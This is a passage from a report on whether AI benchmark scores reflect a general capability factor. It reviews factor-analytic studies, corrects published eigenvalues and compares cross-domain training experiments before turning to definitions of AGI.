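| Huang and Gu | 5,055 | 858 items from 6 benchmarks | Factor model for right and wrong answers | 3 | – |

A dash means that the researchers judged their model in other ways.

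These results are not fully independent, because Ilić and Gignac, Hardy and colleagues, and Huang and Gu all used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models on Hugging Face. Many of its entries are variants of the same original models, so even a sample of 5,055 systems provides less information than the same number of unrelated systems would.

### One set of correlations, several counts

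Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count factors. Suppose there are three mathematics tests and three language tests, and that each score, rescaled to a variance of 1, is

score = 0.8 × general factor + 0.4 × subject factor + remainder.

In this example, three tests measure mathematics and three measure language. Each test has a loading of 0.8 on a general factor and 0.4 on the factor for its subject, and the three factors are uncorrelated. Two tests of the same subject then correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and two tests of different subjects correlate at 0.8² = 0.64. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 2(0.80) + 3(0.64) = 4.52, or 75% of the total variance. The second is 1 + 2(0.80) − 3(0.64) = 0.68.

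*Kaiser's rule*, a common heuristic, keeps only components with an eigenvalue above 1, because any other component explains no more variance than a single test does. The rule gives one factor here, although we built the scores from three.

Another researcher might want each test to depend mainly on one factor. Statisticians can do this by *rotating* the factors. Rotation describes the same correlations along different axes, like Thurstone's arrows. In this example, a popular rotation method called varimax gives two uncorrelated factors. The mathematics tests load 0.8 on one and 0.4 on the other, and the language tests do the reverse. Tests of the same subject still correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, and tests of different subjects at 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.64. Neither factor looks general any more, because each mainly affects the tests of one subject.

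So different researchers can report one, two or three factors from the same data. The larger counts in the table are therefore weaker evidence against a general factor than they seem.

Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors using Kaiser's rule and a target of explaining 85% of the variance, and they do not claim that eight is the only correct number. The factors group tasks in ways that a reader of the task descriptions might not expect. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA loads on a factor they call graduate-level reasoning, while TriviaQA loads with tasks about long documents. Two language models suggested the factors' names after seeing summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings, so the names are interpretations. The 946 correlations among the 44 tasks are estimated from only 60 models, so the finer divisions among the eight factors could easily change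 in another sample.

Huang and Gu had far more data. They chose three factors because the result was stable and easy to interpret across random splits of the data, but that doesn't show that two or five would have been worse. After a Varimax rotation, the factors largely corresponded to particular benchmarks. One depended mostly on GSM8K's school word problems, another on two benchmarks of everyday knowledge (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), and the third on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. These data could also contain a general factor that the rotation spread across the three.

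Burnell and colleagues called their three factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next words of a text), and allowed them to correlate. Their 29 models were too few for a precise analysis. Their *root mean square error of approximation* (RMSEA), a common measure of misfit, was 0.26, while values up to about 0.06 count as a close fit. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples gave much the same three groups of tasks, which is some reassurance.

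They conclude that the models' capabilities are not a single thing. But comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlated with language modelling at 0.22. A general factor above these three, with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling, would reproduce all three correlations almost exactly. Three positive correlations can often be reproduced this way, so the fit doesn't prove that a general factor exists, but their result doesn't rule one out.

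### Six structures compared

Hardy and colleagues addressed the question more directly by fitting competing structures to the same answers. Their six benchmarks cover knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), a mixture of hard reasoning tasks (BBH), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), multi-step informal reasoning (MuSR) and instruction following (IFEval). The benchmarks together contain more than 20,000 items, too many to analyse at once, so Hardy and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of items from each benchmark, fitted the structures to each set and combined the results.

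| Structure | What it assumes | RMSEA | AUROC | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark has its own factor, unrelated to the rest | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| Single factor | One general factor explains every correlation | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor affects items only through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark factors can correlate in any pattern | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
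| Bifactor | Each item depends on a general factor and on an unrelated benchmark factor | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Correlated bifactor | As in the bifactor model, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

RMSEA measures how well each structure reproduces the correlations among items, while AUROC and average error measure how well it predicts answers that Hardy and colleagues did not use to fit it.

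A structure with an independent factor for each benchmark predicts answers as well as any other structure, because a model's other answers on a benchmark are a good guide to its next one. But it implies that different benchmarks are uncorrelated, so it fits the observed correlations worst. People implicitly assume this structure when they read each benchmark as a measure of a separate ability. A single factor fits the correlations much better but predicts answers slightly worse, because it ignores whatever is specific to each benchmark.

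The correlated bifactor model comes closest to the observed correlations but predicts new answers badly. Hardy and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a flexible model has adapted to chance features of the data. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because the correlated-factors structure has only nine more adjustable numbers than the hierarchical one (15 correlations between factors instead of six loadings), yet its AUROC is 0.73, compared with 0.94 for the hierarchical one. Some of the drop could come from difficulty in estimating the factor scores.

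They prefer the bifactor model because it does well on all three measures and is still fairly simple. It also fitted significantly better than each simpler structure in every set of items they drew. One can therefore reasonably say that AI systems have both a general capability and several separate ones, as in the example of six tests.

Both models fell short on another common index, where 0.95 usually marks a good fit. The bifactor model had a median of 0.80 and the single-factor model 0.70. Hardy and colleagues reply that statisticians set such cut-offs using samples of a few hundred people and fewer than 30 items. That is a fair point about the cut-offs, but it doesn't make the model complete. They also acknowledge that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor, because it absorbs other irregularities. Nobody had checked whether this happens with language models.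 The evidence that a general factor exists is therefore better than the evidence for any estimate of its strength.

A benchmark factor could just be leftover noise. One way to check is to look for something that changes it but leaves the general factor mostly alone. Developers often use *instruction tuning*, which means training a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. In Hardy and colleagues' estimates, models labelled as instruction-tuned on the leaderboard were 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor, 1.03 lower on the MuSR factor and only 0.22 lower on the general factor. Burnell and colleagues had found a similar split in older models, where instruction tuning correlated at 0.44 with reasoning and at −0.50 with language modelling. Neither study was an experiment, and tuned models may differ from others in other ways, but noise would be unlikely to produce effects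 this large.

Some of the six benchmark factors have better support than others. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably each factor could be measured in new data, on a scale where 1 means no measurement error. The median estimate was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for instruction following and 0.62 for mathematics, but between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. The BBH factor also had almost no relation to a model's size or to any kind of training they recorded. Perhaps only two of the six are clearly distinct abilities, though larger sets of items might show that the others are distinct too.

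### Item dependence and benchmark totals

All six structures assume that the factors account for everything the items have in common. Once we know a model's factor scores, its answer to one item should give no further information about its answer to another. Hardy and colleagues found pairs of items that violated this assumption under every structure. Such a pair might, for example, share an unusual answer format that some models misread.

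They also shuffled the items among the six benchmarks at random and refitted the structures, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. Which benchmark an item belongs to therefore explains only part of what items share beyond the general factor, and some of the rest is shared by items from different benchmarks.

Dependence of this kind makes a benchmark total less precise than it would be with the same number of independent items. Suppose a model has an even chance on each of 100 items. If its answers are independent, the standard error of its score (the typical size of a chance deviation) is 5 percentage points. Suppose instead that the items come in ten groups of ten and the model gets each group either all right or all wrong. The benchmark then has ten independent results, and the standard error is about 16 points. A lead of 8 points over another model would look substantial in the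 first case and mean very little in the second. Near-copies also give the skill they test extra weight in the total.

Another weakness of totals, even when the items work perfectly, is that six of them cannot determine the bifactor model's seven factors. If the general and specific loadings are equal on average within each benchmark, raising an AI model by one unit on the general factor and lowering it by one unit on all six specific factors would leave its total on every benchmark about the same. Items that depend mostly on the general factor would reveal the change, but each total adds them to items that depend mostly on the specific factor.

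In practice this matters most at the top of a leaderboard. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, the two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. The new leaders may not be the best models either, because such rankings are uncertain. Huang and Gu calculated that, for each of their three factors, any of the five highest-scoring models could have been first, and many models' possible ranks spanned dozens or even hundreds of places.

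### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer examined whether the strength of the general factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Twenty-two had results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming. He divided these 22 models into four periods and ran a separate principal component analysis for each.

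The first component's share of the variance rose to 92% in the second period and fell to 64% in the last. Krakauer attributes the rise to developers all using larger models and more data, which improved every ability together. On this account, the share fell because developers later specialised, and models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

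The eigenvalues behind this story need some correction. Four standardised tests have a total variance of 4, so their four eigenvalues must add up to 4. The first eigenvalue is the first component's share times 4:

| Period | Models | First component's share | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue, as published | Sum of the two | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 3.16 | 1.24 | 4.40 | 0.83 |
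| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 3.68 | 0.28 | 3.96 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 3.20 | 0.49 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 2.56 | 1.88 | 4.44 | 1.41 |

In the two periods with the fewest models, the first two eigenvalues add up to more than 4, which is impossible. The likely cause is that the calculation divides by the number of models, n, when it rescales the scores, but by n − 1 when it computes the correlations. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1), an increase of 50% with three models and 14% with eight. Krakauer's appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, as this explanation predicts. The shares are unaffected because they are ratios. After the correction, the second eigenvalue for the earliest period falls below 1, so Kaiser's rule no longer suggests a second factor there. The second eigenvalue for the last period is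 still 1.41.

The bigger problem is that the last period contains only four models. For a parallel analysis, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times. With seven models and four benchmarks, 5% of the shuffles produced a first eigenvalue above 2.56, which is 64% of the total. With only four models, chance would produce a share that large more often. The last period's 64% is therefore compatible with no relation among the four tests, and also with quite a strong one. Krakauer could not apply the shuffling test to this period and says that its second factor remains unconfirmed. In the samples where he could apply the test, no second component passed.

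The fall between the two middle periods has better support. With GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark and seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer interprets this as real divergence between models, since each period is too short for general progress to have much effect. But seven models per period is still very few, and the fall can also be explained without specialisation.

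The six-test example shows how this could happen. Suppose we choose systems that are closer together in general capability, so that the general factor's standard deviation halves, and change nothing else. Each test's variance falls from 1 to 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.52. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.32/0.52 = 0.62, and tests of different subjects at 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. The first component's share drops from 75% to 53%, and the second eigenvalue rises from 0.68 to 1.31. Kaiser's rule now gives two factors instead of one, even though every test depends on the same abilities as before.

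Something like this may have happened in Krakauer's data. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, so the stronger models had less room to differ on the easier benchmarks. When he pooled models from all periods on the original four benchmarks, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance.

Krakauer also argues that specialised abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor. After he subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. Most of this negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on at least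 one other. If the remaining scores have equal variance on all five benchmarks, the average correlation must be −1/4, whatever the models are like.

MATH and GPQA Diamond departed from this baseline, with a remaining correlation of 0.59, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, with one of 0.53. These correlations could reflect a real division between hard reasoning and more routine procedures, or a difference in difficulty, because models approached full marks on the easier pair while still improving on the harder one.

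### A stable population and diverse tests

The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and tests diverse enough to cover the relevant abilities, and that psychologists can usually meet these conditions but AI researchers cannot. The structure of human abilities changes little from decade to decade, while developers replace the leading AI systems every few months. Psychologists also spent decades assembling a varied set of tests.

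The first condition matters because an ability that all systems share, like adults' ability to recognise familiar faces, produces no factor. Suppose four systems have mathematical abilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and all have a reading ability of 40. A test of sums measures mathematics alone, questions about a story measure reading alone, and the score on word problems is the sum of the two abilities:

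| System | Sums | Story questions | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Scores on sums and word problems correlate perfectly, while scores on story questions do not vary. A researcher would find one factor, mathematics, even though reading contributes at least half of every word-problem score.

If we add four older systems with the same mathematical abilities but a reading ability of 0, the correlation between sums and story questions across all eight systems is 0, while word problems correlate with sums at 0.49 and with story questions at 0.87. A single factor cannot produce this pattern, so reading appears as a second factor, even though the original four systems have not changed. An ability that every system lacks, such as memory storage in GPT-4 and GPT-5, is hidden just as reading was among the original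 four.

The second condition helps explain why the factors in these studies so often resemble the list of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found a factor for following instructions because they included IFEval. Huang and Gu had no comparable benchmark and found no such factor. Burnell and colleagues' language modelling factor rests mainly on four tests, three of which directly measure how well a model predicts text. Without those tests, the factor probably would not have appeared.

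The ADeLe Team attributes the conflict among one-factor results, three-factor results and Epoch AI's two components to changing populations and narrow tests. This is plausible, though different methods can produce the same conflict from a single set of data. The team also considers it inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three capabilities and that their profiles are jagged. That objection holds against anyone who equates the number of factors with the number of abilities, but not against the bifactor view. In the example of six tests, the first component accounts for 75% of the variance in the population. Even so, a system two standard deviations above average on the mathematics factor and two below on the language factor would do better on mathematics than on language by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 standard deviations.

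### Size and capability

A wide range of model sizes can also strengthen the general factor, as it probably did in Ilić and Gignac's sample. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that factor analysts who ignore size can measure it by accident. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to, so a general factor that only reflects the number of parameters would have little of it.

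An invented example shows how large the effect could be. If two tests correlate at 0.70 and each correlates at 0.75 with the logarithm of model size, the correlation between them among models of the same size is

(0.70 − 0.75²) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.31.

Kearns compared factor models with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict an AI model's performance from its size and the resources used in training. One version, observational scaling laws, reduces benchmark scores to a few principal components and uses these to predict results on other tasks. Factor models allow for measurement error but leave out the AI model's size, while observational scaling laws leave out measurement error, so their components can predict results on new benchmarks poorly.

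He combined the two in what he calls the *structured capabilities model*. In it, a model's size affects its capabilities, which affect its scores, with some error. Using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, he found that this model fitted better than ordinary factor models after allowing for complexity, and no longer had one dominant factor. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

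This is good evidence that an analysis should include size, but it does not show that the general factor is an illusion. If larger models are more capable at almost everything, size is one reason for their general capability. Controlling for size shows only which abilities go together among models of similar size. Hardy and colleagues kept the general factor and found that it rose with size more consistently than any specific factor did. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a linear relation with parameter count would account for only 29% of the variance in general factor scores.

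## Why scores on different tasks rise together

A general factor describes a pattern in test scores but does not show what produced it. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with the example of small lakes. Suppose that lakes with cleaner water also tend to have more plants and more kinds of fish. A factor analysis of these measurements would find a strong general factor, but a biologist would not have to conclude that a single underlying quality produced it. Clean water may help the plants, for instance, and the plants may help the fish.

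Benchmark scores could also correlate for several reasons. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what would happen if a developer gave one system extra training in mathematics and changed nothing else:

| Possible cause | Why mathematics and coding scores correlate | Effect of the extra training on coding |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Both depend on it | Coding improves if the training raises the ability |
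| Overlapping elements | Both use some of the same smaller skills | Coding improves to the extent of the overlap |
| Mutual help | Each ability makes the other easier to develop | Coding improves, perhaps only with further training |
| Shared training data | Systems trained on more or better text do better at both | None from this cause |
| Model size | Larger models do better at both | None from this cause |
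| Developers' choices | Developers with more resources train for both | None from this cause |

These causes can combine. A larger model might have more of one underlying ability, or it might be slightly better at each of many unrelated skills.

### Overlapping elements

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson spent decades arguing that Spearman's correlations did not require a general factor. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) traces his insight to 1914. Thomson proposed that the mind has many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. He left open what a bond is. Some might be inherited and others might come from education.

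Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and that a person's strength in one has nothing to do with their strength in any other. Each test draws on a random half of the elements, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Two tests then have about 250 elements in common. If each element has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 500 and the shared elements give the two scores a covariance of 250. The correlation is 250 / 500 = 0.5. More generally, if two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of N elements,

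r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

Each pair of four such tests correlates at about 0.5. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 3(0.5) = 2.5, so the first component accounts for 62.5% of the variance, even though the example contains 1,000 unrelated strengths and no general ability. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that with this many elements, it makes little difference whether a test draws exactly half of them or includes each with a probability of one half.

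The model also passes Spearman's check on four tests, because each correlation equals the product of two loadings, √p₁ × √p₂, as it would with a single general factor. Correlations alone are therefore not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson merely divided *g* into parts. He argues that the elements produce correlations only because they help with whatever test uses them, so together they amount to a stock of general ability. The algebra partly supports this argument. A person's total strength over all 1,000 elements correlates with each test at √0.5, or 0.71, which equals the test's loading on the general factor.

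However, practice would have different effects under the two explanations. Suppose practice for one test strengthens all 500 of its elements equally. Another test uses about 250 of these, so its score rises about half as much. If the practice had instead raised a single ability that both tests depend on equally, both scores would have risen by the same amount.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three older objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, even though they should draw on few elements. Second, scores for repeating a list of digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests with little in common correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes removes one ability and leaves the rest intact. These objections seem to count mostly against the assumption that tests draw their elements at random,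 and less against overlap in general.

Benchmarks overlap in some obvious ways. A language model usually has to follow the instructions in the question, keep track of intermediate steps and give its answer in the required format, whether the subject is chemistry or tax law.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called *mutualism*, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. In their model, the level x of ability i grows at the rate

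aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ.

Here a is the speed of growth and K is the level the ability would reach without help, which depends on things like the size of the relevant brain system. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + ΣMᵢⱼxⱼ.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. Every M was 0.05, and the values of K averaged 3 and were uncorrelated. The abilities nevertheless ended up correlating at close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. Solving the equation for these values shows why:

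xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 values of K) / 1.05.

The same sum appears in the formula for every ability, so it acts as a general factor and gives a correlation of 0.51. But the sum combines several resources rather than measuring a single one, so one person's may be high because of memory and another's because of language.

When they also tried stronger links within groups of four abilities (0.08) than between groups (0.02), the result was four correlated factors with a general factor above them, much like the levels in CHC theory. In some cases, mutualism and a factor model imply exactly the same correlations, so correlations that fit one fit the other equally well.

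Mutual help takes time to work, which suggests the general factor should be stronger in older children than in toddlers. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) examined this in about 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor became somewhat stronger up to about age 10, but most or all of the increase seemed to come from age groups taking different numbers of tests. This result counts against mutualism in people, though the study had important limitations.

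Something similar could still happen while a language model trains. For example, a model that has learned to read well can learn more from a mathematics textbook. Developers could test this by leaving one kind of text out of the training data and seeing which other abilities get worse.

### Dates, data and the choice of benchmarks

AI systems' scores on different tasks also rise together for reasons that do not apply to people. Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping collections of web text, that developers try to do well on known benchmarks, and that later models are better than early ones at almost everything.

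To see how much the general improvement matters, he fitted a straight line between release date and score on each of five benchmarks, using 19 models. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. After he subtracted these trends, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations remained positive.

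Progress over time therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern, although 19 models are too few for precise estimates. Model size could still explain the rest, because developers often release a large and a small model on the same day.

According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, differences in models' release dates help explain why METR's time horizons correlate highly with FrontierMath scores even though current models differ on the two.

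The choice of benchmarks could also make measures agree. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", meaning that their content depends partly on the models they measure. For example, people who design a new benchmark usually leave out questions that current models find easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons both showed faster progress from 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real change if the same design habits affected both.

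### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind its index to see what variation remains after accounting for general capability. It kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had results at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI used the highest. It estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. These estimates may make the scores look somewhat more orderly than they are.

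The first component accounted for about half of the variance, close to the usual figure for *g* in people. All its weights were positive. The twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, and their squares made up 80% of the sum of all the squared weights. The component is therefore close to a plain average of many benchmarks.

The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with components from random data. These were its largest weights:

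| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning about pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

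Relative to its general level, a model that scores high on this component does better at long practical tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The 2026 indices by subject showed a similar contrast between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

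Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such a large first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes unrelated work. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of this work, and scores still rise together.

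There are examples of both in AI. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. By contrast, training language models to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better at many language tasks than systems built specifically for those tasks.

Benchmark scores cannot be used to tell which of the two worlds we are in. In an invented example, four systems score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on mathematics, and each gets the same score on coding. In the deep world, the systems have different amounts of one ability. In the contingent world, each developer ran separate training programmes for mathematics and coding, and developers with more money did more of both. The scores are the same in both worlds, with a correlation of 1 and a first component that accounts for all the variance. To tell the worlds apart, somebody would have to stop the coding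 programme and check whether coding still improved.

Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on software and practical work and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that one strong ability and a few minor special skills would produce the same pattern. A better argument is that developers spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if general training were enough. But they might do this even if the material also helped with other work.

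One test would be to check whether a benchmark that measures something unusual correlates with general capability. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what its training included. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known ones may be a biased sample.

### Training on one domain and testing on others

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Researchers make several copies of one model, train each copy on a different subject, and test all the copies on every subject. The copies have the same size and earlier training, so neither can explain why their scores differ.

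Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning, and each copy trained on 5,000 problems from one subject. The logic problems were about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types of task. These were the gains, in percentage points:

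| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The results for logic and puzzles rule out a single ability as the whole explanation. Training on each task improved scores on that task far more than training on the other did. If only one ability had changed, the copy with more of it would have done better on both tests, however hard they were. A general ability could still exist alongside more specific ones.

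Mathematics scores, by contrast, rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on. In a purely contingent world, training on islander problems should not help with algebra. But some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at around 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics, it still scored below 20%. It may have learned mainly to finish its answers and put them in the right form.

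Cheng, Hao and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) by training each copy until its scores levelled off. They used two larger Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and 3,000 examples from each of six subjects. Scores in mathematics, coding and science again improved with training on other subjects. Scores in logic, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables improved mainly with training on the same subject. Within mathematics and coding, training on other subjects raised scores more on easier tests than on harder ones.

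Cheng and colleagues think that the models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in their original training, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything brings this knowledge out. Logic puzzles were rarer in that training, so the models had to learn new skills for them. Yang and colleagues suggest the same explanation, which would mean that shared training data explains much of the apparent generality. This is plausible, but testing it properly would require models whose original training contained known amounts of each subject.

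The gains in mathematics are even harder to interpret because, as Cheng and colleagues note, other researchers have improved models' mathematics by rewarding random or even wrong answers. This effect is often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. If random rewards help, a gain in mathematics after training on logic does not show that the logic itself helped. Experiments like these need a copy of the model trained with random rewards for comparison.

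How a model learns also matters. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy used reinforcement learning and was rewarded for correct final answers. Another learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model. Each average in the table covers four tests:

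| Type of test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Huan and colleagues report that the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 60.0 on other reasoning tests, but the four scores they list average 51.0. About two-thirds of the model's gain on these tests came from one planning test, on which it scored 11% before training and every trained copy scored between 65% and 69%. The average gain on the other three tests was about 9.5 points.

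Imitation raised mathematics scores by 22 points but more than halved the average on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions about a conversation. A large rise in mathematics scores therefore does not guarantee a rise in general capability. Someone who believes in one underlying ability could reply that imitation damaged how the model answers but not its ability. That may be partly right, since the imitating copy scored about 2% on two of the four tests, which looks more like a failure to answer properly than a loss of knowledge.

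Huan and colleagues suggest that imitation does more harm because it changes the model's internal activity more. Their measurements support this for mathematics. But for the tasks that need little reasoning, the average change was nearly the same with both methods (38.2 for imitation and 36.9 for reinforcement learning), so the size of the change cannot easily explain why one copy got worse and the other improved.

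Other experiments suggest what carries over between subjects. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to run code while solving mathematics problems and then also did better in fields such as physics and biology, where it used its tools more and wrote shorter answers. The researchers conclude that it learned habits of tool use that do not depend on the subject, which fits Thomson's overlapping elements well. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8% even though the models remained poor at the games. The researchers credit a shared skill in handling constraints, but without a comparison using random rewards, this is only one possibility.

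Training on one subject can also lower scores on another, which neither of Epoch AI's worlds allows for. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained only on science scored 38% on the science test, but 25% after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and then science scored 41%. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of mixed ones raised scores on a competition mathematics test from 16% to 22%, but lowered scores on a simple coding test from 82% to 73%.

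Mixing the subjects avoids much of this harm. When Yang and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, science and logic together, it scored 80%, 40% and 95% on the three tests, compared with 83%, 38% and 88% for models trained on one subject each. A developer who trains a model on a mix of subjects can therefore raise all the scores together, even if learning some of the skills does little to improve the others.

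## What each view implies for defining AGI

Even if developers can raise all of a system's scores together, someone still has to decide which scores matter and how high they must be for the system to count as AGI. The two earliest uses of the term differ on this. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can take over essentially any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg independently suggested the same term as the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition also requires a system to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created.

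Imagine a system, M, that is better than nearly everyone at mathematics and programming. It scores 90% in nine of the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* and 0% in the tenth, long-term memory storage. Someone who explains her company's accounts to M on Monday has to explain them again on Tuesday. M might come close to Gubrud's definition for work that fits into one session. It is less clear that M meets the book's definition, because it forgets by the next day whatever it has learned to solve. The views in this report also give different verdicts:

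| View | What would count as AGI | Evidence needed | Verdict on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general capability | A score above some chosen level | Results on many benchmarks, or on tasks of known length | Yes, if the level is within its reach |
| A profile of human abilities | Human level in every ability on the list | Tests of each ability, with results from people | No, because of its memory |
| Task demands matched to system levels | High enough levels for a chosen set of tasks | Items with rated demands | Depends on the tasks |
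| Even success up to a level of difficulty | Success on nearly all tasks up to a chosen difficulty | Results at every difficulty | No, if recalling a phone number counts as easy |
| Efficient learning | Learning new tasks about as efficiently as people | Unfamiliar tasks and a record of practice | Possibly, if learning within a session is enough |

M would do well on a general index because few benchmarks test memory across sessions. Whether it counts as an efficient learner depends on when it is tested. M could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game and win it within an hour, which would raise its score under Chollet's formula. If the tester came back the next day, M would have to learn the game again.

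### Strict and lenient averages

M's ten scores average 81%. A second system, N, has the same average because it scores 81% in every domain, but unlike M, it can remember what people tell it. The geometric mean is 81% for N and 0% for M, because it multiplies the scores together and one of M's is zero.

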